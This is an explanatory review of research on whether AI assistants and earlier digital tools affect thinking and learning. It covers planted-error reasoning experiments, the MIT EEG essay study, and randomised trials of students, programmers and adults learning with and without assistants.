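Older people who use digital tools tend to have less cognitive impairment than those who don't, the opposite of what we would expect if years of use wore down basic abilities. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) pooled 57 studies with a total of 411,430 adults over 50. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58 per cent lower odds of cognitive impairment than non-users. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, that would mean about 10 in every 100 users. Users also had a 26 per cent lower rate of cognitive decline. Benge and Scullin suggest that technology may build a "technological reserve" by keeping people mentally active, in touch with others and reminded of things they need to do.

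The studies were observational, so nobody was assigned to use or avoid computers. Scientific American points out that people in the early stages of cognitive decline may be less likely to take up technology, or that a third factor may affect both. One longitudinal study, *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, found that people who stopped shopping online had faster memory decline. Giving up online shopping is unlikely to damage memory much, so it seems more likely that people stopped because their memory was failing.

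Benge and Scullin's results in *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026) held up after they adjusted for education, income, health and other influences, but researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. Benge and Scullin count 15 studies that controlled for socio-economic status and 22 that controlled for health.

The meta-analysis is still strong evidence against the claim that ordinary use of digital technology causes dementia, because a large harm is hard to reconcile with such a large difference in the other direction. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of AI assistants, because the participants, whose average age was 69, had learned to read, calculate and find their way long before they owned a smartphone. Learning to use a computer was also demanding mental work for many of them.

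### Why the losses were tolerable

Across these tools, people lost some information and some skills, but basic abilities such as attention and working memory showed little sign of change. There is less evidence on basic abilities than on skills, because hardly anyone has tested basic abilities before and after years of using a tool. But the evidence fits with what psychologists have learned from trying to improve these abilities. Cash and colleagues cite a review which concluded that training, when it helps, mostly helps people use their mental resources more efficiently and does not give them more.

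Earlier tools did weaken some skills, as people had feared. The losses were tolerable because the tools were usually available and reliable, and because people could manage without the skills that faded. People also limited the losses by taking precautions. Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators became cheap, and airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. If the fears about calculators and autopilots now look exaggerated, that may be partly because teachers and airlines acted on them, so the past is a poor argument for doing nothing about assistants.

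### What is different about assistants

In an interview for *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026), Gilbert recalls earlier fears about Google and television and says that anyone who raises the same fear about AI needs "a really good argument" for why this time is different. He distinguishes the ability to do something from the incentive to do it. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but they can still memorise one if they need to. He accepts that technology can distort people's incentives to do what is best for them, but doubts that it changes basic human abilities.

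Critics can offer several reasons why assistants might be different, including the range of work they take over. A calculator does arithmetic, but its user still has to decide what to calculate and what the result means, while an assistant can do all three. Evan Risko, who studies offloading, told Pillay that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours", such as analysing information and making decisions. If people lose only the skills they hand over, as Cash and colleagues expect, a tool that takes over many skills could do much more damage than a calculator, even if basic abilities stay intact.

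*A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that the kind of harm may also be different with generative AI. Research on older digital technologies mostly describes disruption to how people allocate their mental resources, while early findings on generative AI suggest that it may erode people's ability to generate ideas and monitor their own thinking. The review presents this as a hypothesis, and cautions that socio-economic status often influences both how people use technology and how well they do on cognitive tests.

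Assistants also make mistakes that are harder to notice. A working calculator is wrong only if someone presses the wrong key, and a driver whose app suggests a closed road will soon see the barrier. A wrong answer from an assistant can read as well as a right one. The computer scientist Zana Buçinca told Pillay that people are assumed to have the expertise to tell when AI is wrong, even though relying on it may stop them from becoming experts. More accurate assistants will reduce this problem, but they will also give people less reason to practise.

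The best-supported difference is that learners can use assistants before they have the skill. A teacher can keep calculators out of a multiplication lesson but can't easily keep an assistant out of homework. Gilbert thinks people should build foundational abilities before they offload them, so he and the critics are closer on children than on adults. His point about maps is also weaker for children. An adult who used to memorise routes can probably do it again with a little practice. A child who has never had to do it can still learn, but that won't help much if their phone fails before they have.

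These differences partly answer Gilbert's challenge, because they are good reasons to expect assistants to affect more skills than earlier tools did, and to affect learners most. But they don't justify expecting damage to attention or working memory, and Gilbert's scepticism about such damage fits the evidence from earlier tools.

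## Do people think less while an assistant is helping them?

The second step of the critics' argument is that people hand mental work to assistants and check little of what comes back. Researchers have tested this by counting how many people accept planted wrong answers, asking people how hard they thought, and recording brain activity during a writing task. This evidence can't establish lasting harm, because someone who puts little thought into one essay may still be just as able to write the next one alone.

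### Planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) distinguish cognitive offloading from what they call cognitive surrender. People who offload hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about it, as an accountant does with a calculator. People who surrender adopt an AI system's answer as their own without checking or reasoning about it. To find out how common surrender is, they ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers to reasoning questions. Most participants could consult an assistant that the researchers had rigged to be wrong about half the time.

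The questions were reworded items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind before the right one. *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) works through the best-known example, which asks for the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost 110 cents together and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat 105. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the pair 120.

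Suppose someone asks an assistant this question and it answers that the ball costs 10 cents, since 110 minus 100 is 10. A person who is still thinking can add up the two prices, get 120 cents and reject the answer, while a person who surrenders types in "10 cents" and moves on. Catching the error takes only a little arithmetic, so people who accept the answer probably haven't tried hard to check it.

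In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a university laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to work without an assistant. The other 238 could choose to consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, through a chat window. For each question, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Across all three experiments, people followed wrong answers 73.2 per cent of the time, a lower rate partly because the researchers paid some of them to be accurate.

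Shaw and Nave count every acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender, which overstates how many errors the assistant caused. The assistant's wrong answer was always the one that people tend to think of by themselves, so many of those who accepted it would have made the same error alone. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People without an assistant got 45.8 per cent of questions right. People with one got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent right when it was wrong, which is about 14 percentage points lower than with no assistant. These averages include questions on which people never opened the chat, so the loss was probably larger among those who did open it.

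The results suggest people thought less. If those who opened the chat had reasoned as well as the people with no assistant, they would have rejected nearly half of the wrong answers, but they rejected only a fifth. This comparison is rough, because people who find such questions hard may be more likely to ask for help.

People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, against 65 for people without it. Part of the increase was justified, because they got about 51 per cent of questions right, some five points more than people working alone, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. But confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after every question, people were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

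People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about three and a half times as high with each standard deviation increase in trust, and much lower for people who scored higher on a short intelligence test. Across all three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also less likely to surrender. However, the researchers measured trust after the questions, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant.

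The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. This lowered accuracy with and without the assistant, but did not reliably change how well people told its right answers from its wrong ones. Money and feedback made more difference in the third experiment, where some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a 20-dollar lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, against 20 per cent in the comparison group. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92 per cent against 88), so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious.

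It seems that many people can check an assistant's reasoning but don't bother when little depends on it. But even with payment and feedback, people in the experiment accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The same people received both, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Outside a laboratory, few people learn within seconds whether an answer was right.

### What people report about their own effort

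Surveys can ask about real work, most of which is unlike a reasoning puzzle. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people whose jobs mainly involve handling information), who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that frequent use was associated with less mental effort, and that participants described a shift from "doing" tasks to "overseeing" them.

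Overseeing an AI can take a lot of thought. An analyst who checks a generated summary against the original report may think harder than one who writes a routine summary. But the survey can't show how well people oversaw the AI, and the planted-error experiments give some reason to doubt they did it well.

Surveys like this can show how people experience their work and when they feel they are leaning on AI, but not how much they actually thought. People are often poor judges of their own mental processes, as the learners in Kornell and Bjork's experiment were. Less effort also doesn't necessarily mean worse thinking, since experts do many things well with little effort.

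The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking also has several possible explanations. Confidence in AI may make people careless. Or people may be most confident in AI on easy tasks, which need little critical thinking anyway. Or they may have checked the AI's work many times, found it reliable and sensibly stopped checking.

Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned students to do the same argumentative writing task with ChatGPT or alone. The ChatGPT group scored significantly lower on a questionnaire about mental effort, attention, deep processing and strategic thinking. Because of the design, neither the task's difficulty nor the kind of person who chooses to use AI can easily explain this difference. The scores were the students' own ratings, though. A student who let ChatGPT write half of the text would be right to report less effort,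 and the ratings don't show whether the remaining effort went into the parts that mattered.

### The MIT brain-recording study

Brain recordings don't depend on people's accounts of their own thinking. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions at the MIT Media Lab. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used no tools. Everyone wore scalp electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The researchers focused on connectivity, a statistical measure of how closely activity at one electrode is related to activity at another.

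Connectivity was strongest in the group with no tools, weaker in the search-engine group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after writing them. In the first session, 15 of the 18 could not quote correctly, compared with 2 of the 18 in each of the other groups.

Kosmyna and colleagues swapped the conditions of the eighteen people who came back for a fourth session, about four months after the study began. The former ChatGPT users now wrote without tools and showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency ranges, which the researchers read as a sign of under-engagement. The people who had always written without tools now used ChatGPT. They remembered more of their essays, and their brain activity resembled that of the search-engine users. The researchers use the term "cognitive debt" for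 the harm they think ChatGPT users had built up by saving effort earlier.

Only this fourth session could show an effect that outlasts the use of ChatGPT, and it is the weakest part of the study. By then, the no-tools group had written three essays unaided, while the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study. Kovanovic and Marrone (2025), in *ChatGPT and “cognitive debt”*, argue that this difference in practice could explain the result. A fairer test would have given the former ChatGPT users three unaided sessions too. Their brain connectivity did rise when they stopped using ChatGPT, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, though not to the level of the no-tools group. Either a lingering effect of ChatGPT or a lack of practice would produce this pattern.

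Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add in their *Commentary* on the study that participants in the fourth session wrote on prompts they had seen before. Separating the effect of a familiar prompt from the effect of changing tools would have required groups that wrote on a familiar prompt with their usual tool.

The study was also small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that it needed about 159 people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. By the same calculation, it needed about 100 even for the more usual 80 per cent chance. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

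The analysis added to the problem. EEG yields a measurement for every pair of electrodes, and the MIT team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on these without making clear how they chose them. Even if the groups did not differ at all, about 50 in 1,000 tests would pass the usual threshold by chance. The team corrected for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how strict the correction was or whether it covered all the tests. They also found contradictions in the paper. For example, in one place the former ChatGPT users quote more accurately in the fourth session than the people who switched to ChatGPT, but in the discussion they quote less accurately.

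Even a solid finding of lower connectivity would not show that ChatGPT had impaired anyone's thinking. Kosmyna told Nature that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, because it can mean that someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed. Lower connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. The tasks also differed, since ChatGPT users could prompt and read while people without tools had to compose every sentence. Because the researchers did not divide the task into stages such as finding ideas and writing them down, the recordings can't show whether ChatGPT users put less effort into composing or spent less time on it.

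The results were also more mixed than the headline finding suggests. The researchers counted the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, which doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was. Stanković and colleagues point out that in one frequency band, the ChatGPT users had more of these stronger connections than the no-tools group.

Participants' difficulty with quoting is better evidence, because the difference was large and doesn't depend on interpreting an EEG. An ordinary explanation is that people seldom remember sentences they didn't write. Search-engine users could quote as well as people with no tools, so memory did not simply get worse as people used more outside help. Quoting a sentence is also a poor test of whether someone understands an argument. The researchers asked participants about their arguments too, but did not report the answers.

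No other team appears to have published a replication. The study was still a preprint in September 2026, when *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, cited it. The researchers call the work preliminary. On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they now write of "potential changes in learning skills" instead of a "likely decrease". The study gives reasonable support to the claim that people who have ChatGPT write part of an essay remember less of its wording and feel that it is less their own, but very little to the claim that ChatGPT harms the brain.

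### When is it rational to follow an assistant?

Accepting an answer without checking it is often sensible, as when people follow a doctor's advice or look up a date in an encyclopaedia. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender "is not inherently irrational", because a system with a better record than the user's may be the best guide available. Their participants also had good reason to expect correct answers, since an ordinary version of ChatGPT would have got most of these questions right and the instructions that made this one give wrong answers were hidden.

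Whether following an assistant improves someone's results depends on how often each of them is wrong. A person who always follows it will be right exactly as often as it is. In the first experiment, people working alone got 46 per cent of questions right, so always following the assistant would beat always working alone if it was right more than 46 per cent of the time. The participants could do with a slightly worse assistant than that, because they rejected wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones. If the assistant is right on a share *q* of the questions, their results imply that people with access to it will get this percentage right on average:

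71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*)

When *q* is above 0.36, this is higher than the 45.8 per cent that people got right alone. The table shows the same calculation for the third experiment.

| Share of questions people got right | Alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | How often the assistant must be right to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
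| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The last column is only approximate for the third experiment, in which each person answered one question without the assistant. But it illustrates that the better people are at a task, the more accurate an assistant has to be to help them. People who received payment and feedback answered much more accurately on their own, so an assistant that was right half the time no longer gave them an advantage. Current assistants are far more accurate than that on short reasoning puzzles, and most people would get more puzzles right by always following the assistant.

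Accuracy alone doesn't settle whether to check an answer, because some mistakes cost much more than others. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 2 answers out of 100, and a two-minute check catches half of the errors. Someone who checks all 100 answers spends 200 minutes to prevent one mistake. That would be absurd for film recommendations, but well worth it for drug doses. In general, a check is worthwhile when:

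chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

By this rule, many people in the first experiment may have been right not to check, since no money depended on their answers. Their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with a tax return or a diagnosis. The third experiment is better evidence because people had 20 cents and a lottery entry at stake. They still followed most of the wrong answers, but those stakes are also low.

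The case for deference is weakest when users can't tell which answers are wrong. An assistant that is right 98 per cent of the time overall may be wrong far more often on obscure questions, yet sound just as sure when answering them. Users who could spot the doubtful answers would check only those, which would save most of the effort and avoid most of the errors. But participants in these experiments followed wrong answers almost as readily as right ones, and their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. People may not get better at this with experience, because users who never discover an assistant's errors have no reason to trust it less.

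The calculation also leaves out what people learn from doing the work themselves. That learning matters little to an office worker who needs a correct figure, but it is the purpose of a student's practice problem.

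## Do people do worse once the assistant is taken away?

To measure how an assistant affects learning, researchers let some people practise with one and others without, then test everyone without it. In several of the best-known trials, people who had used an assistant did worse on the test than those who had not, but in others they did as well or better. The results conflict partly because the trials differ in what people were learning, how long they had and what they gained by learning it.

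### Fractions and reading passages

In the first of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 354 American adults worked through 15 fraction problems online. About half had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so these participants could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

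People could skip any problem by pressing a button. Wrong answers had no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so anyone could have typed in a guess instead. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a skip as a decision to stop trying, and use the skip rate to measure persistence separately from ability. The separation isn't perfect, because people who don't know how to divide fractions will also skip. The table shows how people did on the final problems in all three experiments.

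| Final problems, all without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI | Effect on solving (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

("After using AI" covers everyone who had access to the assistant, including a few who ignored it.)

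Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the loss. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying from the assistant. This check and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the control group. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while similar people stayed in the AI group.

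Experiment 2 fixed this problem. All 667 participants first did three easy fractions alone, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. This time the two groups lost similar shares of their members (12 and 13 per cent). The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared before the final problems, so that both groups had help taken away. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from −0.36 to −0.03, so the true effect could be moderate or close to nothing. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time if the assistant had no effect on persistence.

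In experiment 3, 201 people read pairs of short texts that disagreed and chose how one author would reply to the other. One group had the assistant for the first five questions and the other didn't, then both answered three more alone. On those last three, people who had used the assistant solved fewer and skipped more, and both differences were statistically significant. This experiment, which had 168 people left after exclusions, is the best evidence that AI reduces persistence.

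Skipped problems counted as wrong, so giving up lowered the score, but that doesn't explain the whole loss. On the reading questions people attempted, former AI users were right about 83 per cent of the time and the control group about 90 per cent.

The instructions may explain some of the remaining difference between the groups. In experiment 2, they strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and to take their time, but told the AI group to use the assistant however they liked. By the final problems, people in the control group were more likely to have paper in front of them.

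### Did asking for answers cause the loss?

After experiment 2, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61 per cent who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, and the 12 per cent who said they had not used the assistant solved 89 per cent. The control group solved 77 per cent. Because people chose how to use the assistant, these differences do not establish that asking for answers harms people, that asking for hints is safe or that ignoring the assistant is best.

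The non-users' results cast doubt on that conclusion. They practised without AI, as the control group did, yet scored 12 percentage points higher. The assistant can hardly have taught them anything, since most never sent it a message. The most likely explanation is that people who ignore an available source of answers are unusually able or conscientious, whereas the control group included people of all kinds. There were only 37 non-users, so chance may also have contributed. Self-selection could also explain the 12-point gap between the control group and the people who asked for answers.

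Liu and colleagues found no significant differences of this kind on the three easy problems at the start. People who asked for answers also scored 11 points lower at the end than at the start, while the control group stayed about level. But the opening problems each took one step, and two of the three final ones took more. People who dislike effort may do as well as anyone on a one-step problem like 1/2 ÷ 1/4 and still give up on a longer calculation.

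A fairer estimate uses only the part of the experiment that chance decided, which was who had access. Suppose the non-users would have scored 89 per cent in either group, since they ignored the assistant anyway. About 12 per cent of the control group should be people like them. For the control group to average 77 per cent, the other 88 per cent must have scored about 75:

0.12 × 89 + 0.88 × 75 ≈ 77

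The people who did use the assistant, for answers or hints, averaged 68 per cent. By this estimate, using it lowered their scores by about seven points. The experiment can't show how much of that came from asking for answers, because people chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints.

### A hint-giving assistant in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) did assign people to different kinds of help. The trial involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, in maths lessons that counted towards their grades. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without notes or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had an assistant that gave answers, much like ChatGPT, and some had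 one that gave hints. Both assistants ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

Pupils with the answer-giving assistant scored 48 per cent higher in practice than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving assistant scored 127 per cent higher in practice, and about the same in the exam as pupils without AI.

The percentages are large partly because everyone's marks were low. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils without AI averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam. The 17 per cent fall was therefore a loss of about five marks, or 0.2 standard deviations, the same size as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

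Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils with the answer-giving assistant did worse in the exam mainly because they had used it as a "crutch", asking for solutions instead of working through the problems. If so, a more accurate assistant would not have prevented the loss. The assistant's mistakes could also have misled pupils, since it was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" But pupils' exam losses were not clearly larger on questions where it had tended to get the matching practice problem wrong.

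The hint-giving assistant also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so the trial can't fully separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accuracy. Although this assistant more than doubled practice marks, pupils who used it learned no more than pupils with a textbook, yet believed they had done better in the exam. Pupils with the answer-giving assistant had done worse but did not think they had learned less.

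### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger loss among people who already had related skills. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

According to Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs Tamkin, the programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. News reports often describe both this result and the Turkish one as a 17 per cent drop, but here the gap is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the control group's score. The paper also puts the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points. The effect size was about −0.74, but this is a rough estimate because each group had only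 26 people. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing their questions.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they got more practice. The result fits the theory of desirable difficulties, in which harder practice can produce more learning. It also worries people who expect programmers to supervise AI, since much of that work is finding errors.

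The researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat 150 dollars, so nobody had a reason to learn more than the tasks required. Many jobs create similar incentives, but a programmer who will need Trio again next week might use the assistant differently.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns of use. Twelve people asked conceptual questions or asked for explanations of the code they were given, and the average score for each of their patterns was at least 65 per cent. Another twelve left the coding or debugging to the assistant, and the average for each of their patterns was below 40 per cent. As in the fraction experiment, participants chose their own approach, and each pattern had two to seven people.

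Their pilot studies also revealed a problem for other online trials. On the first recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of the no-AI group used AI anyway, despite explicit warnings. The researchers switched platforms and checked screen recordings. Trials that only ask people not to use AI, as Liu and colleagues did, can't rule out this cheating, which could make an assistant look more or less harmful than it is.

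### A test after 45 days

Most of these tests came within minutes of practice, but Barcaui waited 45 days in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025). He randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study artificial intelligence with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test. According to ScienceAlert, the ChatGPT users averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others averaged 6.85.

This is the best evidence here that the loss can last for weeks. It doesn't show why the ChatGPT users remembered less. They may have learned less from each hour of study, or studied for fewer hours because they finished sooner. A teacher could fix the shorter study time by setting more work.

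In their trial, Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found that people who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but monitored their own work less, which the researchers call "metacognitive laziness". ChatGPT didn't detectably change people's motivation. Monitoring one's own work less ought to reduce learning eventually, but the trial detected no difference in learning.

### The trial in which AI users learned more

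*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write a short essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and staff supervised the rooms. All the students then took a five-question test without AI. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, both without AI. They had not been told about these later tests, and hardly any had read more about the topic.

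Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test than students without it. A week later, they were 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead. About half of the gain lasted when measured in percentage points, and about three-quarters when measured in standard deviations, because scores on the later test, which was longer, were less spread out. The later test gain and a gain of 0.24 in the quality of the later essays both fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

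Students who had been allowed AI while studying were more likely to break the rules during the test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating accounts for about a fifth of the first gain. Leaving out the students who admitted breaking the rules reduced the gain to 0.15. Nobody appears to have broken the rules in the second session a week later, so cheating probably didn't inflate that result, though it is less precise.

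Study time probably explains part of the difference from the other trials. Both groups at Middlebury studied for about 33 minutes, so AI couldn't reduce learning by letting people stop early. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. The Middlebury students also had a reason to learn, since each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. In the fraction and programming experiments, people earned the same amount however much they learned.

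The kind of material may matter too. A clear explanation of gene editing gives a student facts to remember, but someone who learns that (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 is 11/20 still doesn't know how to work it out. This can't be the whole explanation, because Barcaui's students were also learning about a topic and did worse with ChatGPT.

Two studies of adults at work-like tasks also found benefits. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people did a task with or without AI, then answered questions about it alone. The AI group kept some of its advantage, and prior use of AI harmed neither more nor less educated people. But the questions came immediately and concerned the same task, so the researchers avoid calling this learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who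 had drafted with AI did better than a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

### Does it matter how people use the help?

Most of these researchers suspect that people learn less when the assistant does the thinking. Much of their evidence comes from comparing people who chose to use it in different ways. At Middlebury, the students who had ChatGPT do the writing for them (only about six) handed in much better first essays, but had no advantage a week later.

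*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied what people said to an assistant while solving puzzles from Connect Four (139 people) and Othello (111 people). Each person solved one puzzle with the assistant's help, then one or two similar ones alone. Those who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to play better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). Explaining a plan may help people learn, or people who already understand the game may have more of a plan to explain. The study excluded people who said they were skilled players, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

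In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help to influence people's choices. The 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order and earned a point for each puzzle they solved. In the middle part of the session, two of the three groups could pay for a hint from a simulated AI, which revealed where one object belonged. The researchers randomly set the price of a hint at 0.1 or 0.18 of a point. People asked for hints about twice as often at the lower price, though that difference was statistically weak.

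Once help was no longer available, people who had been offered cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for people who had been offered expensive hints and 92 for people who had never had hints. All three groups were equally accurate. Because the price was random, this is some evidence that easy help slows people down later.

Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for a hint. After accounting for this, they detected no difference based on how many hints people asked for. If working alone first caused the improvement, people could take as much help as they liked, provided they tried first. But the participants chose when to ask, so the more determined ones may both have waited longer and learned more.

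The strongest evidence comes from experiments that assign people to use the same tool in different ways. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, including the Turkish trial. Some instructed the assistant to withhold answers, and others gave learners written guidance or required them to take notes. In four of the six, steering people to do more of the thinking themselves raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference to what they learned. So the way people use an assistant seems to affect how much they learn, and doesn't just reflect better learners using it differently. But these experiments compare one use of AI with another, and the better use may still be no better than a textbook, as in the Turkish trial.

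### Why reviews of the research report large gains

Meta-analyses have found much more positive results. Fan cites one by Deng and colleagues (2025) that put the average gain from ChatGPT at 0.7 standard deviations. A later one by Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), on mathematics education, put the gain from AI at 0.42, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72. It also found signs of substantial publication bias. When researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find a benefit, the published average is higher than the average of all studies run.

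Another reason is that many studies test people while they still have the tool, or straight after using it. In the Turkish trial, pupils with the answer-giving assistant scored about half a standard deviation higher than the control group in practice, and 0.2 lower in the exam. A meta-analysis would therefore record the same trial as a large benefit if it used the practice marks, or as a harm if it used the exam marks. Fan reports that reviews which separate these kinds of result describe the research as showing a "short-term boost, uncertain transfer".

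Another 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in results between studies that used different measurement tools or lasted different lengths of time. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the meta-analysis compared types of test rather than tests taken with and without AI, and a pooled analysis can easily miss a difference if only a few studies fall into one of the categories.

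Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised experiments by other researchers in which learners took the final test without AI. On average, learners who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This is far smaller than Deng and colleagues' 0.7, but it is still a gain, so the research doesn't support a general claim that people learn less when they have AI.

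The average covers very different tools, though. Many studies in this field test assistants restricted or adapted for teaching, and some compare AI with another teaching method instead of with ordinary study. A pupil who uses ChatGPT to finish homework is using something closer to the answer-giving assistant tested in Turkey.

### Missed learning or lost skill?

Most of these trials tested people who were learning something new, so they provide evidence about whether people fail to form skills, but little evidence about whether they lose skills they already have (deskilling). The fraction experiments don't show deskilling either, although most of the adults had learned fractions years before. A quarter of an hour with an assistant can't have erased what they knew. The control group had just done about a dozen problems alone and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many in the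 AI group had been copying answers. The AI group probably just lacked recent practice, which they could make up in a few minutes.

A loss of persistence might be more serious. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. If so, daily use could make people steadily less willing to try. But people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at suddenly losing the assistant, and that annoyance would soon pass. The three final problems were too few to show whether people were recovering.

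Small losses could also add up if a student uses the same kind of help for every topic, especially in mathematics, where later topics depend on earlier ones. The total harm over a year would be less than the loss from one lesson multiplied by the number of lessons, because students revise before exams and teachers go back over what a class has not understood. The trials mostly gave students no chance to catch up in these ways.

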